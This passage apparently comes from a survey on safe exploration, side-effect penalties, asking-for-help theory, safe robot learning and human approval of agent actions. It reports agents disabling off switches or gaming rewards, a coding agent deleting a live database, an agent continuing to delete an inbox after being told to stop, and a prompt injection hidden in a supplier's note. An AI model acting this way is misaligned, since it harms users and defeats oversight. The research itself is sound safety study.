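The choice of baseline can create harmful incentives, as Krakovna and colleagues show in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, so agents with either relative reachability or AUP learned to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

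Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but introduces an incentive for the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. On a second belt, the agent earns a reward for lifting off a vase before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so its survival counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Agents learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt.

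At each step, the AUP formula compares acting with doing nothing from now on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the experiments, this stepwise baseline avoided both problems. It has trouble with delayed effects, because a vase the agent places on a belt is still whole one step later. To detect such effects, the agent has to simulate both futures further ahead, which requires a model of the world.

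AUP agents without such a model failed a test in which they could disable their own off switch. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so comparing the two choices over one step shows almost no difference. If the auxiliary goal is to stay on, disabling the switch adds 1 to the penalty. It would add 250 if the comparison were with being shut down, given the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

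The off switch is also the reason that AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding from its operators. Krakovna and colleagues object that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent judged against that baseline incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

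### Tests in SafeLife

These grid worlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns reward by creating or destroying cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the agent can disturb some of them just by walking close. The side-effect score measures how much the final positions of the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent.

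Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. Their agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise that number. In the standard schedule, it then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

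| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The improvement was uneven, and the agent still did considerable damage on every task. Most tests used the environments the agents had trained in. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more environments, though agents trained with AUP still caused fewer than agents trained without a penalty.

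A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. Agents trained this way disturbed fewer green cells than AUP agents on two of the three tasks without random cells, but they consistently earned less reward, and they usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random. AUP probably interfered less with the task because it only lightly penalizes changes that the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

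Some of the results are hard to explain. In the small grid worlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects, and about five were enough. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, while four or eight did worse. The weight also mattered a great deal, since the agent became more conservative at $\lambda = 0.5$ and stopped moving at higher settings.

For outcomes that nobody would accept even once, the training schedule is a more serious problem. No penalty applies during the first 1.1 million steps, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can still make damaging mistakes while it learns.

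### Setting the weight automatically

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to agents built on language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each action the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and adjusts the weight:

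$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a harmful action raises the weight by $0.99\eta$ and each harmless one lowers it by $0.01\eta$, so 99 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below $\alpha$ for any sequence of situations, provided the agent stops causing harm once the weight is high enough. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the measured rates came close to the targets.

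This solves the problem of choosing $\lambda$, which earlier versions of AUP left to trial and error. But like the Lagrange multiplier, the weight rises only after harm has occurred.

### Large changes and harmful ones

The main objection to all these measures is that the size of a change is a poor guide to how bad it is. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that it is hard to define a side-effect measure that suits many settings. For example, after an assistant sends the offensive email it should never write, it can still open the same files, write other emails and pursue almost any auxiliary goal as well as before. Nobody can unsend that email, but nobody can unsend a polite one either, so the two would receive about the same penalty. A designer could add an auxiliary goal that depends on the recipient's good opinion, or an evaluator that scores tone, but only after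 thinking of that particular harm.

Conversely, a robot that clears away a derelict shed at its owner's request makes many states unreachable and so incurs a large penalty. The designer can lower the penalty's weight until the job is worth doing, but that also reduces the protection for the neighbour's fence. Raising the reward for the job instead makes any shortcut through the fence more valuable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, and learning those weights from human feedback. That would probably help with both the shed and the email, but it requires asking people what matters, which the general measure was meant to avoid.

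These measures are more likely to detect something like the PocketOS deletion, since losing a live database puts many goals out of reach. But the agent would have had to calculate the penalty from its own predictions. By its own account, it believed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. If so, it would have predicted a small change, and the penalty would have been small too. The agent needed to notice that it didn't know which environments used the volume, and to ask before deleting it.

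### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when asking can work. A person who checks every action needs to be there all the time, whereas their agent decides for itself when to consult a mentor. At each step $t$ it sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks, in which case the mentor shows what they would do. Each action has a probability $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's record over $T$ steps is the product of these:

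$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Most learning theory adds up payoffs, so a good average is enough. When payoffs are multiplied, a good average is not enough because small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

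The agent never observes the probabilities. In life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, and by then it is too late to learn from it. The agent therefore has to learn entirely from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

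$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

An action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the current situation as the action the mentor would take now. The possible difference in safety grows with the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help falls towards zero, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as $T$ grows, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

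The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Local generalization limits the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess to 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

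### When asking is enough

The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent must know in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's, with a finite Littlestone or VC dimension. Both are standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of answers a set of policies could fit. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any one region.

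The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. On other steps it picks a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy would take. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action for a similar input, and if not, it asks the mentor. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If the mentor had only ever gripped foam blocks quickly, for example, a robot would ask before gripping a glass bottle that way.

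For inputs described by $n$ numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

With one number and a million steps, that allows a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, it allows a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, and halving the regret would take about two million times as many steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so these worst-case bounds guarantee very little for a robot that works from a camera, though a real agent may do much better.

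Avoiding catastrophe is also easy for an agent that never does anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to reward. They give the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess between them, but a mentor can show it the right one. Under similar assumptions, they prove that an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the environment.

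Earlier work had reached parts of this result. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper on pessimistic agents describes an agent that plans for the worst of the world models it still considers plausible and can defer to a mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object that such work mostly addresses only safety, and that its reward guarantees only require the agent to do as well as possible after whatever mistakes it has already made. An agent stuck with low reward forever would still meet that requirement.

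Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) does guarantee reward. The agent can even do better than its mentor eventually, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the world, and the agent has to update the probability of each hypothesis as it learns.

### Abstaining without a mentor

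A mentor may not be available, especially if thousands of agents are running at once. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) instead let the agent safely do nothing. At each step, it either follows an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. They assume the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

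One theorem shows that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if inputs can be unfamiliar enough. Another shows that if every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can safely learn which ones are harmless, so a cautious agent has to abstain throughout and give up any reward it might have earned.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around familiar situations and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell permanently. So the agent still learns about harm inside the region by causing it. They intend the region to allow only mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic.

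However, the region's size depends on how long the agent will run. Its radius is $\ln T$, which is 13.8 for a million steps and 20.7 for a billion. An agent built for a million steps would never act on an input at a distance of 15, but one built for a billion steps would, because it has more time to make up the loss. Liaw and Plaut admit that no error in their model is irreparable for every $T$. A longer run doesn't make an unacceptable outcome acceptable, so the model leaves out the worst cases.

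### What the proofs need

Kosoy's guarantee needs no measure of similarity between situations, because it covers only a finite number of states. The guarantees in the three papers Plaut co-wrote all depend on measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a sensible measure would have to place the two spots far apart. Their agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the full description that distance is based on, but they concede that detecting unfamiliar situations is still difficult.

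At PocketOS, a command to delete a staging volume would have looked almost the same as the command that deleted the live database. An agent that compared only their text would have found the second command familiar and gone ahead. A measure of similarity could have separated them only by accounting for what else was stored on the volume, which the agent didn't know.

The theory also assumes a mentor who answers at once, follows a fixed policy and is almost always safe. A person who gets tired, changes their mind or takes an hour to reply doesn't meet these conditions. The mentor must be this safe because the guarantee only brings the agent's record close to the mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to use an agent there.

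## Whether an agent can learn what is forbidden without doing it

The four approaches differ in what someone has to know in advance. An agent that learns from a penalty can start with no information about danger, but the penalty has no effect until the agent causes an accident. Shields, blockers and mentors can prevent even the first accident, but only because someone already knows what an accident looks like or how the machine behaves. The choice among the approaches depends on whether that knowledge is available and how hard it is to collect.

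### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors. One leads to the room where it works and the other to a shaft that destroys it. The doors look identical, each is equally likely to lead to the shaft, and the robot has no other information about them.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot opens the left door. It can use any learning algorithm, and it can choose at random. But everything it has observed so far would be the same whichever door led to the shaft, so $p$ is also the same in both cases. Its chance of destruction is

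$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every value of $p$ gives the same result. A larger penalty or a better planner doesn't help, because neither gives the robot any information about the doors. The robot can only do better by opening neither door, which is safe but useless.

One fact from outside the robot's own experience is enough to change this, even if the fact is uncertain. If someone labels the doors and the label is right 99% of the time, a robot that follows it has a 1% chance of being destroyed.

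Trial and error is more useful when dangers follow a pattern, as real ones usually do. Suppose a robot must pass through ten pairs of doors, and one door in each pair opens onto a shaft. If the shaft is always on the same side, an owner with a spare robot loses at most one. If the side varies at random, a robot has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through all ten. But even when the side is always the same, the owner has a 1 in 2 chance of losing a robot, which is too high if the loss is unacceptable even once.

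*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) makes the same point about robots in general. Without some assumption about how a machine will respond to commands, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Research on safe exploration is therefore largely a search for easy and reliable ways to get the missing information.

### Judging imagined behaviour

A person may know that an action is dangerous but never think to mention it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a method called ReQueST, which involves showing the person invented episodes and asking them to judge each one.

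It starts with a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The program uses this model to invent an episode $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, by solving

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \big[\,J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)\,\big]$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is how likely the episode is according to the model, $J(\tau)$ is an estimate of how much the person's answer would teach the agent, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the episode has to be. The program uses four versions of $J$ in turn:

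- One looks for episodes on which several copies of the learned reward model disagree.
- One looks for high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the reward model overrates.
- One looks for low predicted reward, which checks whether the reward model has the right idea of danger.
- One looks for episodes unlike any that the person has already judged.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the reward model on the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after that, using both models to plan.

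In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, so it rarely went near the trap, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Agents trained with feedback only about places they had visited learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent recognised every unsafe position and never entered the trap.

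The test favored the method. The labels came from a program that never made mistakes, not from a person. Reddy and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to zero, which let ReQueST request labels for any point in the square, and they had designed the task so that this setting should perform best. In a car-racing game, where people would find impossible scenes hard to judge, realistic episodes worked best.

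A more serious problem is that the predictive model was trained on random exploration, which can itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that one model can serve many later tasks, so the unsafe exploration happens only once. That doesn't help if even one accident is unacceptable, but they also suggest training the model on data from people who explore safely.

### The test with real people

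In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with an agent that collected apples in a simulated 3D arena, which it saw through a first-person camera. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena, with instructions to explore thoroughly but stay away from the edge. A neural network learned from about 15,000 of these episodes to predict what the camera would show after any series of movements. It then generated short clips of imagined behaviour. For each of 700 clips, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to rate how good each moment was, from −1 to 1, with negative values near the edge. The rating took another 10 hours.

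For comparison, the researchers trained a model-free agent with a reward of 1 for each apple and a penalty of 1 for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Penalties of 5 and 10 prevented it from learning the task. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls.

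Reducing more than 900 training falls by a factor of 20 still leaves at least 45, all of them mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. This seems plausible for an arena with a visible edge, though the contractors risked nothing by falling, and people driving a real machine might behave differently.

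To test whether the contractors' falls had also taught the agent what to avoid, the researchers removed every unsafe episode, retrained the predictive network, and collected new judgements on the clips it produced. The final agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to avoid falling even though nobody fell in the remaining episodes, which a model-free agent cannot do.

The agent could learn to avoid the edge without going over it because the edge is visible from a distance and the contractors had marked approaching it as bad. Some dangers have no visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest that a robot might learn from dropping plastic cups, but this works only if it applies what it learned to porcelain.

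A second version of the arena stored the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, as in the tampering experiments of Uesato and colleagues. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart and hardly did the task. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could collect apples, but that agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

The whole procedure took about 170 hours of human work for one small arena. Performance fell gradually when the researchers used less data, so a version that takes less human work and performs somewhat worse is possible. A task such as helicopter aerobatics would be much harder to cover, because few people can safely explore what a helicopter does. The method also depends on people recognising danger. Rahtz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks, but warn that future systems might tamper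 with their rewards in ways people cannot recognise.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

An engineer may already have a policy that is slow but safe, perhaps from a simulator or from records of earlier operation. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback while the agent learns a better one. Their algorithm, SOOPER, puts a limit $d$ on total cost, as in a constrained decision process. Before each action $a_t$ in the real environment, it checks whether

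$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The first term is the discounted cost so far in the episode. $Q_c$ is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and then follows the safe policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the safe policy selects the action.

The estimate is cautious because it adds a margin for uncertainty. Several neural networks predict the next state, and the margin grows with their disagreement. Suppose a small car has used 0.3 of a limit of 1, and a shortcut is predicted to use another 0.4. If the networks agree, the total is 0.7 (ignoring discounting) and the car may take the shortcut. If they disagree enough to add 0.5, the total is 1.2 and the safe policy takes over. After the car has driven nearby a few times, the margin might fall to 0.1, and the car may then try the shortcut.

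The agent does its riskier learning inside the predictive model. A simulated episode ends wherever the check would fail, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore does better by finding routes that pass the check and earn more reward than the safe policy. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the networks disagree, which gradually extends the region where it may act.

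Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the safe policy stays within the limit under every model of the environment that is still plausible. It also assumes that the true environment is among those models and changes smoothly, with known bounds on how quickly. In the two-door case, someone would have to supply a policy that already avoids the shaft.

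The researchers tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. The first policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout. It also stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks where they had deliberately trained the first policy on slightly wrong physics.

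This is good evidence that an agent can improve on a real machine without first learning from repeated crashes. But the guarantee covers expected cost, so it permits occasional accidents, as the gripper's breakage limit does. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work. They also reset the car after each episode, which would be impossible after some accidents.

### Planning for several possible worlds

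Vignola and colleagues object that a charge for uncertainty can make the agent too cautious. Their method draws a set of complete models of the environment, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, each consistent with what the agent knows. It then looks for a policy that would be safe in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1,\dots,M$$

Here $J_c(\pi,f^m)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is correct, and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. If the sampled models differ in how well a car's tyres grip, the car has to brake early enough for the one with the least grip. As the car collects data, the range of plausible grip narrows, and it can brake later.

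In the two-door example, the shaft would be on the left in some samples and on the right in others, so neither door would be safe in all of them. The robot would stay where it was until it had better information.

The agent also has to collect that information. The method requires the policy to pass through enough states about which the model is uncertain to reach a set total, instead of giving a bonus for exploration. If the policy with the highest reward already does this, the requirement changes nothing. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn safely.

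The safety proof depends on at least one sample being close to the truth. If the true environment departs from the initial model by at most $B$, on a standard measure of complexity, the number of samples needed for confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-n\,(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)}$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $n = 3$, $B = 1$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 109,000 samples. With $n = 6$ it comes to about 4 billion. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, which may well be true, but the proof doesn't cover the smaller number.

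It also requires a known value for $B$ and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, in every environment the initial model allows. An agent that only moves from one safe policy to a similar one may never reach the best policy. For example, it will not find a better way of driving if every series of small changes leading there includes an unsafe way of driving.

The method stayed within its limit in every episode of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that used only the average prediction broke the limit on both. The researchers then tested a variant on a race car, starting from recordings of the real car and using several neural networks in place of the samples used in the proof. In three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average estimate of cost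 had higher costs.

The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres, so a light touch had a lower cost than a crash. The two race-car studies share four authors and much of their set-up, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

### Taking over when the robot is in trouble

Sometimes the available knowledge is about how to recover from a dangerous state. For instance, a controller can help a stumbling robot regain its balance without being able to make it run. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) lets such a controller take over whenever a robot's height or tilt leaves a set range, which is narrow at first and widens during training.

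This creates a problem for learning, because some of the actions in the data are not the agent's own. If training treats them as the agent's, it credits the agent for recoveries that it didn't perform. SafeExplorer corrects this by updating the policy only from steps inside the safe range, $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{M}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\, G\right]$$

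Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $G$ is the return of the whole episode, including recoveries. A separate term trains the agent to copy the recovery controller, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

The table compares SafeExplorer with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over ten training runs on each of three simulated robots. The last column also counts falls during the recovery controller's training.

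| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a runner that moves in a flat plane | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant, with four legs | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1, with four legs | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer measure for someone who doesn't already have a recovery controller. Most of the danger has moved from training on the task to training the recovery controller, where it is harmless if an accurate simulator is available. Reusing the controller can spread those falls over many tasks, but a designer who starts without one still has thousands of falls on the Ant and the Go1.

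A bad controller can also be worse than none. On the Ant, 8.7% of attempted recoveries ended in a fall. Two other methods that used the same controller each had more than 50,000 falls, well above PPO's total. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training. They say that all their results come from simulation and don't guarantee anything about real robots, and 830 falls would probably destroy a real Go1.

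Even simple geometry can provide some of the missing knowledge. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a person guide a robot arm through a task once, at a safe distance from obstacles. While the arm practises, a program compares its position with a short, moving section of that path. If the arm is more than 2 cm away, the program brings it back to within 5 mm, unless that would move it backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

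Liu and colleagues trained policies for six tasks on two real robots, such as plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer with a hook. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, every policy succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. A similar system with 20 demonstrations but no corrections succeeded in between 0 and 20. The automatic corrections worked about as well as a person who watched and intervened throughout, and they cut the training time for hanging up a spoon from 70 minutes to 35.

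These figures measure success, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the arm hit something, so the experiment doesn't show how many accidents the rules prevented. In most tests, the corrections stopped permanently once the arm had succeeded in an episode with fewer than 10 of them. The plug-insertion policy later found a path of 54 steps, compared with the person's 99. The shorter path is useful, but it means that the arm had left the path the person knew to be safe. The rules depend on one demonstration, and Liu and colleagues say that the rules cannot handle tasks that fail in many different ways.

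### What a language model already knows

All these methods need new information for each machine or task. A language model, however, has already learned from a lot of text in which people describe accidents and complain about each other's conduct. It can probably tell that a wet mop doesn't belong in an electrical socket without anyone having to try it. Amodei and colleagues recommend learning about tigers from a book rather than from a tiger, and the model's training text serves the same purpose as the book.

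For a long time robots could not use knowledge written in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes roboticists explaining in 2009 why they could not build in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A model that takes instructions in English removes that particular obstacle.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduces ASIMOV, a large set of test questions, some with images, about whether behaviour is safe in context. The paper also tests constitutions, which are written rules that a designer places at the start of a model's instructions. People can write these rules, or a model can generate them from undesirable situations by summarising what would prevent each one. Automatically revising either kind of rule can then bring a model's answers closer to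 the desired ones.

Generating rules from situations should cover more cases than a short list of abstract laws. A rule about keeping water away from sockets is also easier to apply than a general instruction not to cause harm. But a model is unlikely to write a rule against a danger it doesn't know about. Text also contains little about individual machines, so a model may know that gears break but not how much force will break a particular gear, unless somebody gives it the manual.

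An agent that can answer a question correctly may also fail to act on the answer. At PocketOS, the agent condemned the deletion only after carrying it out. The case also resembled that of the two doors, because a volume that only staging used would have looked the same to the agent, and it could not have learned which one it had by reading about other people's databases.

### Broken hardware and unsendable messages

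The evidence that agents can learn to avoid harm without causing it is strongest for hardware. Sensors can measure force, tilt and collision energy, so a program can measure the harm without human feedback. Hardware can also usually start safely, for example by moving slowly. The race cars, trained under these conditions, stayed within their limits from their first real episodes. However, the limits allowed some contact with a tyre, and three or five training runs are too few to reveal a rare disaster, so an engineer who cannot accept even one broken gear still needs a fixed stop on the joint.

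None of these experiments involved messages, and no sensor measures how offensive an email is. Messages are easier in one respect, though, because people can judge unsent drafts, as Dai and colleagues' raters did. Judging drafts doesn't require the learned simulator that Reddy's method uses to show people bad behaviour that never happened.

However, the judgement itself is less certain. Two people who watch a robot fall will agree that it fell, whereas Dai and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a response was safe. A draft also doesn't always contain what makes it unacceptable. Suppose an assistant writes identical emails to two clients, cheerfully asking after their husbands, one of whom died last week. If the assistant knows the same things about both women, it cannot use general knowledge of grief to work out which email to hold back. Someone who knows the clients could,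 and a draft, unlike a car approaching a wall, can wait until that person has read it.

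## Whether people notice the action in time

Requiring a person to approve actions, such as sending an email, prevents a bad action only if the person recognises it as bad before it happens. They can miss it because it happens too fast, the request doesn't show its effect, or they have stopped reading the requests. Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission very often.

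### Actions that are too fast

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and continued when she told it to stop. Evidently no control outside the agent required her approval before each deletion.

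People may miss an agent's actions even when they are watching closely. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated a graphical interface, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

Holding a coding agent's every action until a person responds gives them time to notice a bad one, but the waiting uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work. In practice, reviewers tend to hurry, and then they see only what the approval prompt makes obvious.

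### Effects that the request does not show

Approval prompts often give the user little information about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format for the reviewer. The command that deleted PocketOS's database would have been just as hard to judge, because the danger came from what else was stored on the volume.

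Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

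Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
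| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 bad requests under each.

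Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and 1 hour 50 minutes with the combined effect. Few people will spend that long on prompts every day.

### People who stop reading

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people who see enough prompts stop paying close attention to them.

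Survey results are similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People seldom overstate their carelessness, so the real figures may be worse.

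Developers who review code carefully don't seem to take the same care when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users of agents hear of more incidents and see more approval prompts.

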